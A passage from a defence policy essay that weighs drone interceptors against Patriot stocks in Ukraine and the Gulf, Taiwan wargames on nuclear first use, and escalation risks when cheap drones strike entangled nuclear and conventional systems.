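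By 3 March the UAE had detected 812 drones and intercepted 755, or 93 percent, according to its defence ministry's figures compiled by Reuters (2026). It had also intercepted 172 of 186 ballistic missiles, and 13 of the other 14 fell into the sea. Nobody outside the Gulf governments has verified these rates, but CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* describes them as consistent with what Ukraine achieves when it has enough ammunition.

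Sources disagree about how often defenders fired Patriots at drones. The Institute for the Study of War says that defenders stopped Iranian drones with air-to-air missiles and machine guns, not with Patriot or THAAD. Bronk says the United States and the Gulf states "often" fired Patriots at drones as well as at missiles. Neither gives a number. The ballistic missiles alone could explain most of the depletion. Breaking Defense (2026) cites an NBC tally of at least 1,372 missile attacks on the Gulf states in the first month. Defenders commonly fire two interceptors at each missile, so that many attacks would use more than 2,700 interceptors.

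Still, firing Patriots at even a small share of the drones would have mattered. If defenders had fired one Patriot at one in every 20 drones, they would have used 220, about two-thirds of what the United States receives in a year. The Gulf states had few to spare. According to JINSA estimates reported by Fox News, Bahrain may have used up to 87 percent of its Patriots, and the UAE and Kuwait about 75 percent. Israel showed signs of rationing and let some cluster munitions fall to save its more advanced interceptors.

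Drones can also strain a defence without using up any Patriots. An air-to-air missile typically costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, and each flight to fire one adds wear to the fighter. Bronk reports that Ukraine used F-16 flying hours and missiles against drones at a rate it could not sustain.

### Cheaper ways to stop a drone

The most successful cheap defence is another drone. According to Meduza, Ukraine tracks an incoming Geran attack drone with radars, cameras and microphones that pick up the sound of its piston engine, and an operator launches a small electric quadcopter towards it. In the last part of the flight, onboard software recognises the Geran and steers the quadcopter into it. AI guidance therefore helps defenders as well as attackers.

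Interceptor drones cost a few thousand dollars each, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine spent three years learning to catch Russian drones* (2026). If one costs $5,000 and it takes two to bring down a $35,000 Geran-2, the attacker loses $3.50 for every dollar the defender spends. The defender's stock is also harder to use up, because workshops can build interceptor drones in huge numbers. Ukraine's defence minister said that interceptor drones destroyed more than 33,000 Russian drones in March 2026. Russia launched only 6,462 long-range drones that month, so most of the 33,000 must have been small battlefield and reconnaissance drones. Since each interceptor normally destroys itself, Ukraine must have used at least about 33,000 of them that month, while Lockheed Martin makes 650 Patriot interceptors a year.

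Interceptor drones accounted for about 30 percent of the long-range drones Ukraine downed by late February, according to its air force (Romanenko 2026, *Interceptor drones down one in three Russian drones*). The defence minister later said that their share of Shahed kills had doubled in four months while deliveries rose 2.6 times (Ukrinform, *Shahed drone interception rate doubled over past four months*). Between December and May, the number of drones getting through each month fell from 987 to 634, even though Russia was launching almost 50 percent more.

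Guns and rockets are cheap too. Ukrainian F-16 pilots use their cannon and the APKWS, a small laser-guided rocket, to save missiles for better targets. The US military had made a similar change against the Houthis. By the Navy's count in January 2025, its ships had fired about 160 five-inch shells in the Red Sea, and American fighters had begun to use APKWS rockets against Houthi drones. But shells and rockets reach only a few miles, so a crew that waits to use them has less time for a second attempt.

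Jamming uses no ammunition, but it is less effective against attacking drones with AI guidance. Welsch (2026) reports in *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XIX* that Russia's newer Geran-4 can keep following its target after losing contact with its operator.

Lasers burn through a drone's skin or sensors, and microwave weapons disable its electronics. Both could fire for as long as they have power, so they would largely solve the problem of interceptors running out if they worked at scale. There is little evidence so far that they do. Israel reportedly sent a laser to the UAE during the war with Iran, according to Breaking Defense, and Black found it unclear how much Ukraine had used its own. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October* (2026) credits aircraft, missile units, mobile gun teams, drone operators and jamming, but doesn't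 mention lasers or microwaves.

Each of these defences, such as a gun team or a quadcopter crew, covers only a small area. Bronk explains that Ukraine succeeds because it has placed many of them in deep belts behind the front, where a drone may have to pass several on the way to its target. That takes a lot of people and land. Bahrain has very little land, and many of its likely targets are close to the coast.

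### Russia's answer was speed

Russia responded to the interceptors by building attack drones with jet engines instead of propellers. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) reports that Russia launched about 350 jet-powered drones in June 2026, about 1,500 in July and about 2,800 in November, when they made up 44 percent of the total. The jet-powered Geran-4 flies at 500 km per hour, roughly three times as fast as the Geran-2, and most quadcopters cannot catch it.

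Ukraine stopped only 55 percent of Russia's jet drones in September. By 6 December it was stopping at least 80 percent, its commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, told reporters (Fenbert 2026, *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*). He put the rate against ordinary Shaheds at 95 to 100 percent, which seems slightly high. A week earlier, Ukraine's General Staff had reported rates of 77 percent for jet drones and 91 percent for drones without jet engines. In that week, 255 jet drones got through, compared with only about 70 of the others (Vivdych 2026, *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*).

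The recovery has relied partly on F-16s, which Drapatyi said shoot down 40 percent of the jet drones Ukraine destroys. He also said that air-to-air missiles are in short supply. Ukraine destroyed 2,688 jet drones in October, so if the same share applied then, F-16s shot down more than 1,000 that month. Jet drones have thus brought back part of the interceptor shortage that the quadcopters had solved, though they strain stocks of air-to-air missiles more than stocks of Patriots.

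Faster drones also cost Russia more. Meduza cites estimates that the jets cost several times as much to build as the older Gerans, and Welsch reports that Russia depends on expensive Chinese engines. Ukraine is developing faster interceptors. It had four designs in field tests by late August and offers grants for interceptors that can fly at least 450 km per hour. An interceptor slower than its target can hit it only from ahead, so the defender has to detect the drone early and launch from the right place. If Ukraine can build the faster interceptors by the thousand, it may regain the advantage it had in May, though they will probably cost more than a few thousand dollars each.

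### Ballistic missiles

None of these cheap weapons can reliably stop a ballistic missile. The Gulf still depends on Patriot and THAAD. Park sees no good substitute for them, because the Navy ships that carry suitable missiles are generally too far away. In Ukraine, only Patriot and the Franco-Italian SAMP/T are effective against ballistic missiles.

Ukraine's results show that stopping drones and stopping ballistic missiles are separate problems. In the 6 July raid, Ukraine stopped more than 90 percent of the drones but none of the ballistic missiles. From September to November, it shot down 26 ballistic and hypersonic missiles. The research group Frontline Data Lab estimates that Russia launched 331 such missiles over 83 days of that period, so about 92 percent got through.

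Ukraine stopped 37 percent of ballistic missiles in the first quarter of 2026 and 17 percent in April. The war with Iran probably contributed to this decline, as the Konrad Adenauer Foundation (2026) suggests that American use of Patriots against Iran had cut the supply. Some of the decline came from a change in Russian missiles, which Welsch reports now dive more steeply at the end of their flight, making them harder to hit even when a Patriot is available.

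Cheap defences help here mainly by sparing Patriots from drones, so they can save only as many Patriots as an army was firing at drones. An army that fires 150 a month at drones would save 150 by switching to quadcopters. Ukraine has probably almost stopped using Patriots this way, so it has few left to save. Even a perfect defence against drones would leave most of its shortage, because firing two interceptors at each of those 331 missiles would have taken about 240 a month, 20 times what it was receiving.

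Ukraine's Lima jamming system is the one partial exception. It has made some Kinzhals, which are air-launched ballistic missiles, miss by a wide margin. But jamming works only against missiles that depend on outside signals, and engineers can redesign those missiles.

### When both sides have cheap weapons

Ukraine's drones are putting similar pressure on Russia. The Russian defence ministry says it destroyed 15,848 Ukrainian drones in November, including 1,441 in one night. The ministry may be exaggerating, and its count may include smaller drones, but Bronk describes Russian air defences as overstretched. Russia has had to move launchers from the front to protect refineries, and its short-range missile stocks are under strain. As a result, more Ukrainian drones and glide bombs are getting through near the front. Welsch sees signs that Russia's stock of missiles for the S-300, a long-range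 air defence system, is also falling.

A country that builds cheap attack drones can therefore use up its enemy's interceptors, but it protects its own only if the drones destroy the launchers and factories behind the enemy's attacks. It also needs large numbers of cheap defences. The US Army's 13,000 Merops interceptors would cover a repeat of Iran's 4,400 drones at two per drone and leave about a third unused, if they were in the right places. Against Russia's November rate of attack, they would last about a month if all the targets were slow enough to catch.

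Where the defender has cheap defences, slow propeller drones no longer threaten to exhaust its Patriot interceptors, and shooting a drone down costs less than building one. Where it lacks them, or faces jet-powered drones, cheap attack weapons make depletion worse. The shortage of ballistic missile defence remains in both cases, and an attacker can concentrate on that weakness. Ukrainian military intelligence says Russia has done this since the spring of 2026, raising its output of Iskander-M ballistic missiles to about 65 a month to exploit Ukraine's lack of Patriots. Iran is less able to choose this approach for now. Kasapoğlu, of the Hudson Institute, expects it to rebuild its drone production much faster than its missile production, and to combine drones and missiles in future raids.

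When both sides have cheap weapons, each has more to fire and needs more defenses. This eases the shortage of strike weapons, but the shortage of the best interceptors stays the same or gets worse.

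## Does running short, or losing, push a state toward nuclear use?

Losing a war seems to push a state toward using nuclear weapons more than running short of munitions does, although a shortage can cause a defeat. If a shortage is dangerous in itself, filling the gap with cheap drones makes nuclear war less likely. But if the danger comes from defeat, drones that save one side may bring the other closer to using nuclear weapons.

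No nuclear-armed state has lost a major conventional war to another, so much of the evidence comes from wargames, in which people play the governments or commanders and make their decisions turn by turn. Since 2024, three American studies have run wargames of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan that turns nuclear. Their conclusions differ, largely because the games were designed differently.

### Three wargames about Taiwan

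After two exploratory exercises, analysts at the think tank CNAS saw little reason for China to use nuclear weapons early in a war, but thought the pressure to do so might grow as conventional stocks ran down (*Avoiding the Brink*, 2023).

The follow-up, CNAS's *Over the Brink* (2024), describes two exercises that began about 40 days into a war, when both sides would have used up many of their best weapons. China was slightly ahead in one exercise and slightly behind in the other. In both, the organisers had China hit several American military targets with nuclear weapons at the end of the first move. The players then fought on for two or three turns.

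CNAS concludes that a long war makes nuclear weapons more attractive, because they can do a great deal of damage with few shots when good conventional munitions are scarce. The setting adds to the temptation, since a few nuclear airbursts over islands and open water might seem more tolerable than a nuclear war in crowded central Europe did during the Cold War. The argument is reasonable, but the games could not test it. The organisers had already decided that China would strike, so the games provide evidence about how people respond to a nuclear attack but very little about what causes one.

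The players made that decision themselves in Azure Dragon, a Heritage Foundation exercise described in *Limited Nuclear War Over Taiwan* (Keay and Peters, 2026). Fifteen people from politics, policy and defence played the game once, in October 2025. It began three weeks into a Chinese invasion of Taiwan set in 2030. China had 20,000 troops ashore and had dropped its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. The United States had less than 40 percent of the munitions and fuel it needed in some categories.

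The war went badly for the Americans. China built up its force on the island to 60,000 and broke out of its beachhead, inflicting heavy casualties on the allied troops sent to relieve Taiwan. American submarines and aircraft wrecked the Chinese navy but could not dislodge the army. In the fourth and last turn, with precision munitions and jet fuel almost gone, the American team sent B-21 bombers to attack Chinese air bases, including some on the mainland, with nuclear weapons. The players on the Chinese side said afterwards that they would certainly have retaliated with nuclear weapons.

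Keay and Peters call this a "capability-collapse threshold". In their view, nuclear use becomes thinkable once conventional forces can no longer carry out their mission, even if the government's survival is not at stake. But the American team was losing as well as running out of munitions, and we cannot separate the two causes from one game. The players' comments afterwards suggest that defeat was the cause. Everyone who filled in the survey agreed that first use could be justified if their own side faced imminent conventional defeat. The American players also thought they should have struck the beachhead earlier in the war, when they had more munitions left. The Chinese team was winning throughout and never seriously considered using nuclear weapons first.

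The largest of the three studies is *Confronting Armageddon*, a joint project of CSIS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Mark Cancian and colleagues (2024) ran a game set in 2028 fifteen times with 85 players. They varied whether American forces could strike the Chinese mainland and whether China had low-yield nuclear weapons. The players acted as military commanders with full control of their conventional forces, and the organisers used probability tables to decide battles. A team had to ask its political leaders, played by the organisers, for permission to use nuclear weapons. The organisers approved every request so that they could study as many nuclear wars as possible, but they did not tell the players beforehand that they would.

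In 12 of the 15 games, the Chinese invasion reached a crisis, usually in weeks three to five, when China had lost too many ships to supply its troops ashore. In seven games, China used nuclear weapons to try to rescue the invasion. Mark Cancian and colleagues call this "gambling for resurrection." Leaders who expect to lose power if they are defeated may accept a terrible risk for a small chance of winning. Three of the games ended in nuclear attacks on cities, with hundreds of millions of casualties.

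In one other game, the United States used nuclear weapons first. The United States and Japan typically lost 270 aircraft and 20 ships in the first week, and some American teams were so shocked that they thought they were losing. One of them fired more than a thousand warheads at China's nuclear forces. The organisers believed that this team would have recovered without using nuclear weapons, so a mistaken belief in defeat was enough. (These counts leave out a few explosions high above the earth that teams used to disrupt electronics.)

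In the same games, American teams ran out of LRASM anti-ship missiles in the first few days, and Chinese teams ran out of the ballistic missiles they were using in the region. Teams could have used nuclear weapons to replace the missing munitions, but Mark Cancian and colleagues found that none did.

| Study | Start of the game | Runs and players | Who used nuclear weapons first | Main weakness |
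|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | about day 40, with China slightly ahead or slightly behind | two exercises | China, because the organisers had scripted it | cannot show what leads to a first strike |
| Keay and Peters | week three, with the United States already short | one game, 15 players | the United States, in the last turn | the American side was both short and losing |
| Mark Cancian and colleagues | beginning of the invasion | 15 games, 85 players | China in seven games, the United States in one | players were commanders, and organisers approved every nuclear request |

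The CSIS-MIT study is the best evidence of the three because it has many runs and let the players choose. The Pentagon paid for both this study and CNAS's, according to Cancian and Heginbotham's *Wargaming Nuclear Deterrence and Its Failures in a U.S.–China Conflict over Taiwan* and CNAS's own report, so funding does not explain why they disagree. But the CSIS-MIT results are not probabilities. Real leaders would probably refuse some of the strikes that the organisers approved. Only about a quarter of the players on the Chinese side were experts on China, and the experts disagreed about whether Beijing would take such a gamble. The organisers also assumed that the invasion would usually start well and then fail, so the game produced far more Chinese defeats than American ones.

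Heritage had run only one game, so its later study, *From Catastrophic Stability to Optimal Instability* (Keay and Peters 2026), used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to play out the war 100 times under each of several sets of conditions. The baseline had the same strain on American munitions as Azure Dragon, and China won 32 percent of the runs to America's 21 percent. Yet the United States used nuclear weapons first in only about 5 percent of the runs, so neither shortage nor defeat was usually enough to make it do so. This is weak evidence, because a single model controlled both sides and worked from data on the original exercise and a prepared set of theories. The results may reflect its instructions more than anything about China or the United States.

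### What can a nuclear weapon replace?

Nuclear weapons can efficiently replace some conventional munitions but cannot replace others. A 10-kiloton warhead, somewhat smaller than the Hiroshima bomb, has the explosive power of 20,000 bombs of 1,000 pounds each. It could destroy nearly every unprotected aircraft at a large air base, so an air force that has run out of missiles for attacking airfields might be tempted to use one.

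A commander who runs out of LRASMs can't simply use a nuclear weapon against ships at sea instead. A Hiroshima-sized weapon has to explode within about 800 metres of most ships to disable them, and according to Mark Cancian and colleagues, neither the United States nor China has a nuclear missile that can home in on a moving ship. In the CSIS-MIT games, the one Chinese team that attacked American ships with nuclear weapons fired 48 high-yield weapons in a pattern, to cover everywhere that a carrier and its escorts might have gone. Nuclear weapons could replace LRASMs against a landing fleet anchored close together off a beach, but no American team chose to use them that way. The American teams still had submarines, other missiles on bombers, and Taiwan's shore-based launchers.

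The most serious shortage left by the Iran war is in Patriot and THAAD interceptors, which nuclear weapons can't directly replace. The United States no longer has nuclear weapons designed to hit missiles in flight. It could use a nuclear weapon against the launchers on the ground, but a nuclear attack on the enemy's territory is a far bigger step than shooting down a missile.

The Chinese teams' choice of targets also suggests why they used nuclear weapons. In six of the seven games in which they did so, they fired at Taiwanese ground forces. If they had wanted to replace their missing ballistic missiles, they would probably have attacked airfields, which are one of the main targets for those missiles. Only one team did, and the others were trying to save an army that was about to lose.

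A shortage matters most when nothing else can do the missing weapon's job and that job could decide the war. A cheap weapon can reduce the pressure toward nuclear use only if it fills such a gap. Thousands of FPV drones in an American warehouse would not have helped the American team in Azure Dragon. Cruise missiles launched from shipping containers might have helped, since they could have hit some of the Chinese air bases without using any jet fuel. But they would have had difficulty destroying aircraft in concrete shelters, and the team also needed air cover for its troops.

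### NATO and Russia

During the Cold War, NATO expected to lose to an all-out conventional Soviet attack in Europe. It deployed thousands of tactical nuclear weapons there and planned to use them first if necessary. Mark Cancian and colleagues note that this plan applied particularly if NATO lacked enough conventional munitions to stop Soviet forces from massing. Shortage and expected defeat both pushed NATO toward nuclear use, and shortage was one reason it expected defeat.

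NATO never had to carry out these plans, so we don't know what its leaders would have done. NATO's own studies concluded that using nuclear weapons on a large scale was unlikely to bring a decisive victory. The Soviets also had tactical nuclear weapons and planned to use them to retake the initiative. Still, the plans show that a government may start relying on nuclear weapons years before it runs out of anything. If NATO had trusted its conventional forces to hold, it would have had less need to threaten first use. Cheap munitions could similarly reduce that need in peacetime, if military planners believe they would work.

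After the Soviet Union collapsed, Russia was in NATO's old position. Its army was weak, so it came to rely on nuclear weapons. Western analysts often call the resulting policy "escalate to de-escalate", meaning that Russia would use a few nuclear weapons to force its enemy to settle. Russia's military doctrine of 2000 allowed nuclear use against a large conventional attack in situations critical to national security. The 2010 doctrine narrowed this to attacks that threatened the existence of the state.

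Kristin Ven Bruusgaard, a Norwegian specialist on Russian nuclear strategy, argues that Russia had less need to rely on early nuclear use as it rebuilt its conventional forces and acquired precision missiles. This is the best historical support for the idea that more conventional weapons can raise the nuclear threshold. But Russia also reorganised its army and bought new aircraft and air defences in those years, so its experience does not show that cheap weapons alone would be enough.

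The link also seems to have weakened since. In November 2024 President Putin broadened the situations in which Russia might use nuclear weapons (Cancian, 2025, *What Wargames Reveal About Expanding the U.S. Nuclear Arsenal*). Russia was already mass-producing its version of the Shahed drone by then. Having plenty of cheap drones did not make Putin's doctrine more cautious, though he was probably also trying to frighten Western governments out of helping Ukraine strike deep inside Russia.

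In the autumn of 2022, Russia came closest to the situation in the wargames. Ukrainian forces routed the Russians in the Kharkiv region in September and then threatened to trap thousands of them near Kherson. Matthew Cancian writes that in October Russia seemed on the verge of using nuclear weapons. It was also short of missiles. That month, Ukraine's defence minister claimed that Russia had only about a third of its precision missiles left.

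The timing suggests that defeat mattered more than the shortage. Western fears of a nuclear strike eased after Russia withdrew from Kherson in November and the front stabilized, but there is little sign that Russia had rebuilt its missile stock by then. Russia also responded to both problems by conventional means, replacing some of the missiles with Iranian Shahed drones and calling up about 300,000 reservists to hold the front. Cheap drones may therefore have slightly reduced the pressure toward nuclear use, though the reservists probably mattered much more. Nobody outside the Kremlin knows how close Putin came to using nuclear weapons, or how much American, Chinese and Indian warnings influenced him.

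Experts who played Russia in a more recent game described a similar motive. *Toward Improved Theories of Victory in Conflicts with Nuclear-Armed Adversaries* (Buchanan, Kearney and colleagues, 2026) reports on a February workshop at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. In the scenario, Russia used four nuclear weapons against NATO to stave off defeat. As in the CNAS exercises, the organisers had scripted the strike, so it is not independent evidence that defeat leads to nuclear use. But the experts said Russia might do such a thing mainly to show resolve and to keep its conventional forces from collapsing. They did not list a shortage of missiles as a separate reason, although some players thought Russia might reach its breaking point when it ran out of resources.

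### The attack on Iran that Trump called off

In the war with Iran, a shortage seems to have made the United States more cautious. On 24 July 2026 the military gave President Trump plans for new strikes, and he told it to hold off, according to Axios sources cited by Fortune (2026). The Council on Foreign Relations cites a report that a lack of interceptors persuaded him to stop. US forces had announced attacks on Iran almost every day for the previous two weeks. A week before the decision, Iran had killed American troops in Jordan, which Trump had called a red line for returning to all-out war.

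A big attack would probably have led Iran to fire missiles at American bases and the Gulf states, and the United States would have needed scarce interceptors to stop them. The pause was short in any case. Finley (2026) reported in *The US says it thwarted an Iranian missile attack* that Iran fired several ballistic missiles at American forces on 28 July. The US military said it intercepted them all.

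About a week after the first decision, Trump called off what he later described as "the biggest attack since World War II". He said he did so on the advice of allies, and also pointed to possible talks over the Strait of Hormuz (Goff, *Did shortage of interceptor missiles stop US strike on Iran?*, 2026). Alhurra (2026) lists disagreement within the military, pressure from allies, limited resources and late diplomacy as causes. An unnamed source told the Washington Post that shortages of interceptors and long-range missiles were part of the reason (*Trump, Hegseth clashed at Camp David over Iran missile depletion concerns*, The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The Pentagon's spokesman called the claims about depleted stockpiles "fictional".

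The shortage probably influenced Trump, as several outlets reported, but it was one reason among several. None of them reported any sign that he considered nuclear weapons instead. Iran has no nuclear weapons and could not threaten the survival of the United States, so Trump could stop attacking without suffering anything like a defeat.

A defender is less free to stop fighting. If American forces ran out of missiles while trying to stop an invasion of Taiwan, calling off their attacks would mean letting the invasion succeed. The attacker could stop, as Trump did, but its leaders might not survive the humiliation. The same shortage can therefore lead to restraint in one war and nuclear use in another, depending mainly on how much the side running short would lose by stopping.

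Filling the shortage could also remove this kind of restraint. With a full stock of interceptors, Trump might have ordered the attack. More munitions would then have led to a bigger conventional war without making an American nuclear strike on Iran any less likely.

### A Taiwan defended by massed drones

Suppose Taiwan had roughly what the studies in an earlier section proposed: tens of thousands of long-range attack drones and explosive boats, several hundred thousand FPV drones near its beaches, and crews trained to use them all.

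This would reduce the number of LRASMs the United States needs and make its leaders less likely to face the situation the American team faced in Azure Dragon. Keay and Peters think that team should have used nuclear weapons against the Chinese beachhead at the start. Drones could do some of the work of attacking the beachhead without crossing the nuclear threshold.

But the drones would do it by making the Chinese invasion fail, and in the CSIS-MIT games a failing invasion was what led to most of the nuclear use. Whether the overall risk rises or falls depends on four things:

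- q, the chance that China invades
- r, the chance that the invasion fails
- u, the chance that China uses nuclear weapons if it fails
- v, the chance that the United States uses nuclear weapons if it succeeds

Ignoring other routes to nuclear war, the risk is

q × [r × u + (1 − r) × v].

In an invented example, q is 10 percent, r is 50 percent, u is 20 percent and v is 5 percent. The risk of nuclear war is then

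0.10 × [0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.05] = 1.25 percent.

Now suppose that drones raise the chance that the invasion fails from 50 to 80 percent. If China is just as likely to invade as before, the risk rises to 1.7 percent. If the drones also make China half as likely to invade, it falls to 0.85 percent. The two effects cancel out when the chance of invasion falls to about 7.4 percent, so in this example the drones have to deter at least a quarter of invasions to keep the risk from rising.

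The result depends heavily on u and v. If the United States were as likely as China to use nuclear weapons in defeat, it would make no difference which side the drones helped, and any fall in the chance of invasion would be a gain. If China were much more likely to use them, the drones would have to reduce the chance of invasion by more to produce a gain. The wargames can't establish how the two countries compare. Chinese teams used nuclear weapons in seven of the 12 games in which their invasion reached a crisis, but very few American teams faced a real defeat, and the organisers approved every request for nuclear use.

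Drones on Taiwan would probably do more to deter China than the same number of missiles in American warehouses. Brookings considers the size of American stocks a small factor in Xi's thinking. Taiwan's own defences affect more directly whether his army can get ashore, and they would work even if Xi doubted that the United States would fight. But weapons can deter China only if it knows about them and takes them seriously, and nobody has yet used drones against a major amphibious invasion.

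The danger also depends on when the invasion fails. In the CSIS-MIT games, it was greatest after a month of fighting, when tens of thousands of Chinese soldiers were stranded on the island and close to surrender. Mark Cancian and colleagues argue that Chinese leaders could not have hidden a defeat like that from their own people. If drones forced the fleet to turn back in the first days, there would be far fewer prisoners. Beijing could say it had only meant to punish Taiwan and had now done so. It would still have most of its missiles, so it could bombard or blockade the island before anyone considered using nuclear weapons.

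If Taiwan used drones mainly to cut off troops who had already landed, it would recreate the crisis from the war games, perhaps sooner. This is a reason to prefer drones and boats that can reach the transports at sea over FPV drones that can only attack soldiers on the beach. An invasion that failed early might still be very bloody. Sinking one transport could kill hundreds of soldiers, and the Chinese public might not believe a claim that the operation had gone as planned.

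Drones would also change what a nuclear weapon could achieve. Chinese strikes in the games destroyed an average of 18 Taiwanese battalions, or 15 percent of the total. Small drone crews spread over a wide area would be harder to destroy, so a nuclear strike on them would be less useful. But two Chinese teams opened the war by exploding a nuclear weapon high above the earth, where its pulse would disrupt electronics without directly harming anyone. That option might be more attractive against a defence that relied on hundreds of thousands of cheap drones built from commercial parts. Taiwan could make it less attractive by storing drones and radios in shielded containers, though this would add to their cost.

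### Cheap munitions or more low-yield nuclear weapons?

CNAS and Heritage both worry about conventional shortages but emphasize different remedies. CNAS wants the United States to buy more of its best missiles and "good enough" weapons that factories can mass-produce, so that it doesn't come to rely on nuclear weapons in the Pacific. CNAS would also consider a small number of nuclear anti-ship missiles, which could solve the problem of hitting a moving ship.

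Keay and Peters also want stronger conventional forces, but their main proposal is for more nuclear weapons in the region, including bombs, cruise missiles and intermediate-range missiles. They go further than CNAS by arguing that the United States should plan to use nuclear weapons first. They think this may be the only way to compensate for an arms industry that can't keep up with a war against China.

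Their GPT-5.1 simulations support having regional nuclear weapons more than using them. When the United States had a larger regional nuclear force, China won 19 percent of the runs instead of 32 percent, and it used nuclear weapons first in about 10 percent instead of 15. When the United States launched a nuclear first strike early in the war, it won about a quarter of the time, slightly more than in the baseline. But 13.7 percent of those runs ended in a general nuclear exchange, compared with catastrophic escalation in 2 percent of baseline runs. A hundred runs can't produce a figure of 13.7 percent, so it must come from a different count.

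Amato (2026), who spent 12 years as the Pentagon's director for nuclear deterrence policy, makes a more cautious case for low-yield weapons in *Not Imaginary*, saying their purpose is to raise the enemy's nuclear threshold. An enemy who is losing a conventional war might use a small nuclear weapon, expecting that the United States would not dare to reply with a much larger one. If the United States could reply on the same scale, the enemy would have less reason to try. This argument led to a low-yield warhead for submarine missiles after a 2018 policy review, which also proposed a nuclear cruise missile for ships and submarines. The Biden administration cancelled the cruise missile, and Congress revived it in 2024. Jay Tilden, a former official whom Amato is answering, considers the gap in US options imaginary because the United States already has enough ways to respond.

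If drones make China more likely to lose a war, Amato's argument implies that American low-yield nuclear weapons might make it less likely to gamble on using its own nuclear weapons. Mark Cancian and colleagues found little sign of this in their war games. The Chinese teams that used nuclear weapons knew that the United States had many more, and it made no difference to them whether it could hit back with 300 warheads or 1,000. No American team thought it lacked the low-yield weapons to retaliate. But the American side already had the weapons in current Pentagon plans, so the games are good evidence against adding more low-yield weapons but poor evidence about what would happen without any.

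Matthew Cancian adds that new nuclear weapons would take money from conventional ones and make American first use more tempting. By one estimate, the nuclear cruise missile would cost $2.1 billion over five years, enough to buy about 700 LRASMs or 38,000 LUCAS drones. Cancian would spend the money on bombers, submarines and long-range anti-ship missiles, and does not mention cheap drones. Those choices fit his war games, in which anti-ship missiles and submarines did most of the damage to the Chinese fleet.

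The 2025 CSIS Project Atom came to a different conclusion from the 2024 CSIS-MIT study. Its introduction, reproduced in The Republic of Agora (2025), says the United States may have to consider relying more on nuclear weapons to manage escalation, in both long wars and sudden crises. CSIS publishes work by many outside authors, so some disagreement is unsurprising, but it shows that experts who study the same war have not settled whether conventional weapons can do enough.

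Cheap munitions would still matter after a nuclear strike, because they would let the United States keep responding with conventional attacks for longer. The experts playing Russia at Livermore thought this would be the worst outcome for Moscow, because NATO could keep wearing down Russian forces without the dramatic escalation that might split the alliance. But Buchanan and colleagues also report that some players on the other side took this restraint for weakness, and that it encouraged more risk-taking in Asia. In the CSIS-MIT games, American teams that ignored a Chinese nuclear strike and kept fighting conventionally usually faced another one. More drones would have let them fight for longer but would not have stopped China from striking again.

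Mark Cancian and colleagues put more weight on diplomacy than on either kind of weapon. They want the United States and its allies to work out in advance what they could offer China to end a failing invasion. One offer in their game was a phased withdrawal, in which Taiwan would let Chinese troops go home and return its prisoners instead of parading them on television. Five of the 15 games ended this way. In the invented example above, an offer that cut China's chance of using nuclear weapons in defeat from 20 to 10 percent would lower the total risk to 0.9 percent, even if the drones deterred no invasions.

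## How could cheap drones put nuclear forces at risk?

A government might use its nuclear weapons if it were facing defeat, or if it believed that the enemy was about to destroy them. Attacks by cheap drones could create that belief, even by accident, because many of the bombers, radars and transmitters in a nuclear force are also used in conventional war. Strategists call this overlap entanglement, and they were worrying about it decades before Shahed drones existed.

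### Escalation that nobody planned

The political scientist Barry Posen described the problem in *Inadvertent Nuclear War?* (1982), an article about NATO's northern flank. The Soviet Union based many of its ballistic missile submarines in the far north. If NATO had hunted Soviet attack submarines there to protect its shipping, it would also have endangered part of the Soviet nuclear force. In his book *Inadvertent Escalation* (1992), Posen argued that ordinary land, sea and air operations could create pressure to use nuclear weapons, even without an accident or anyone wanting a nuclear war.

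Johnson (2021), in *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines*, sets out Posen's three causes of inadvertent escalation. States often can't tell whether a rival's weapons are for attack or defence, so they assume the worst. Leaders at war must act on confused and incomplete information. And many armed forces favour offensive plans. Johnson suggests that AI could worsen all three, partly by leaving leaders less time to decide.

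Caitlin Talmadge applied the idea to China in *Would China Go Nuclear?* (2017). She uses the term "conventional counterforce" for attacks with non-nuclear weapons that destroy or endanger an enemy's nuclear ones. In testimony to a congressional commission, *The U.S.-China Nuclear Relationship* (2021), she described the targets the United States would probably attack in a war over Taiwan, each for a good conventional reason. Sinking Chinese attack submarines would protect American ships but also remove the escorts of China's missile submarines. Destroying air defence radars would help American aircraft reach conventional missile bases but also open a path to nuclear ones.

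Talmadge thinks Chinese leaders might tolerate any one of these losses but see all of them together as an attempt to disarm China. They might then choose limited use of nuclear weapons as the least bad response. In 2021 she considered the risk very low in absolute terms, but growing.

### Three routes from a drone strike to a nuclear crisis

James Acton, a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment think tank in Washington, describes three routes to escalation in *Inadvertent Escalation and the Entanglement of Nuclear Command-and-Control Capabilities* (Belfer Center, 2018). Cheap drones could cause escalation by any of these routes.

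One risk is misinterpreted warning, in which a country mistakes a conventional attack for preparation for a nuclear one. Suppose that Russia is fighting NATO and that American defences are intercepting most of its conventional missiles. To blind those defences, Russian agents drive a truck close to an American early-warning radar and launch 20 drones at it. The radar is also used to detect nuclear missiles heading for the United States, so officials in Washington could wrongly conclude that Russia had attacked it to prevent the interception of an imminent, limited nuclear strike.

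Acton calls another route the damage-limitation window. Acton and Panda (2026), in *Nuclear Weapons and the Future of American Power*, explain that US war plans include the option of destroying an enemy's nuclear weapons before the enemy can fire them. American forces would need radars, satellites and communications to find mobile launchers and direct interceptors. If Chinese drones disabled several of the radars, Washington might fear that it could no longer limit the damage from a later nuclear attack, even if it didn't expect one that day. It would then have a reason to act before it lost more equipment. Drones would probably matter less here than anti-satellite weapons, because much of the equipment is in orbit.

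The third route, crisis instability, mainly concerns China and Russia, which fear that the United States could disarm them. Suppose American drones hit a Chinese missile brigade, two coastal radars and a naval transmitter in one week. Chinese leaders might feel they had to use their nuclear weapons or lose them. More likely, they would threaten to use them or send mobile missiles out of their garrisons to hide. American satellites would detect the launchers leaving, and Washington might mistake this precaution for the start of an attack.

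Acton considers threats and further conventional strikes more likely than immediate nuclear use in all three cases. Nobody would mistake a quadcopter for a nuclear weapon, so the danger from small drones comes from what they hit. A low-cost cruise missile, however, may look much like a nuclear-armed one on radar.

### How exposed is each part of a nuclear force?

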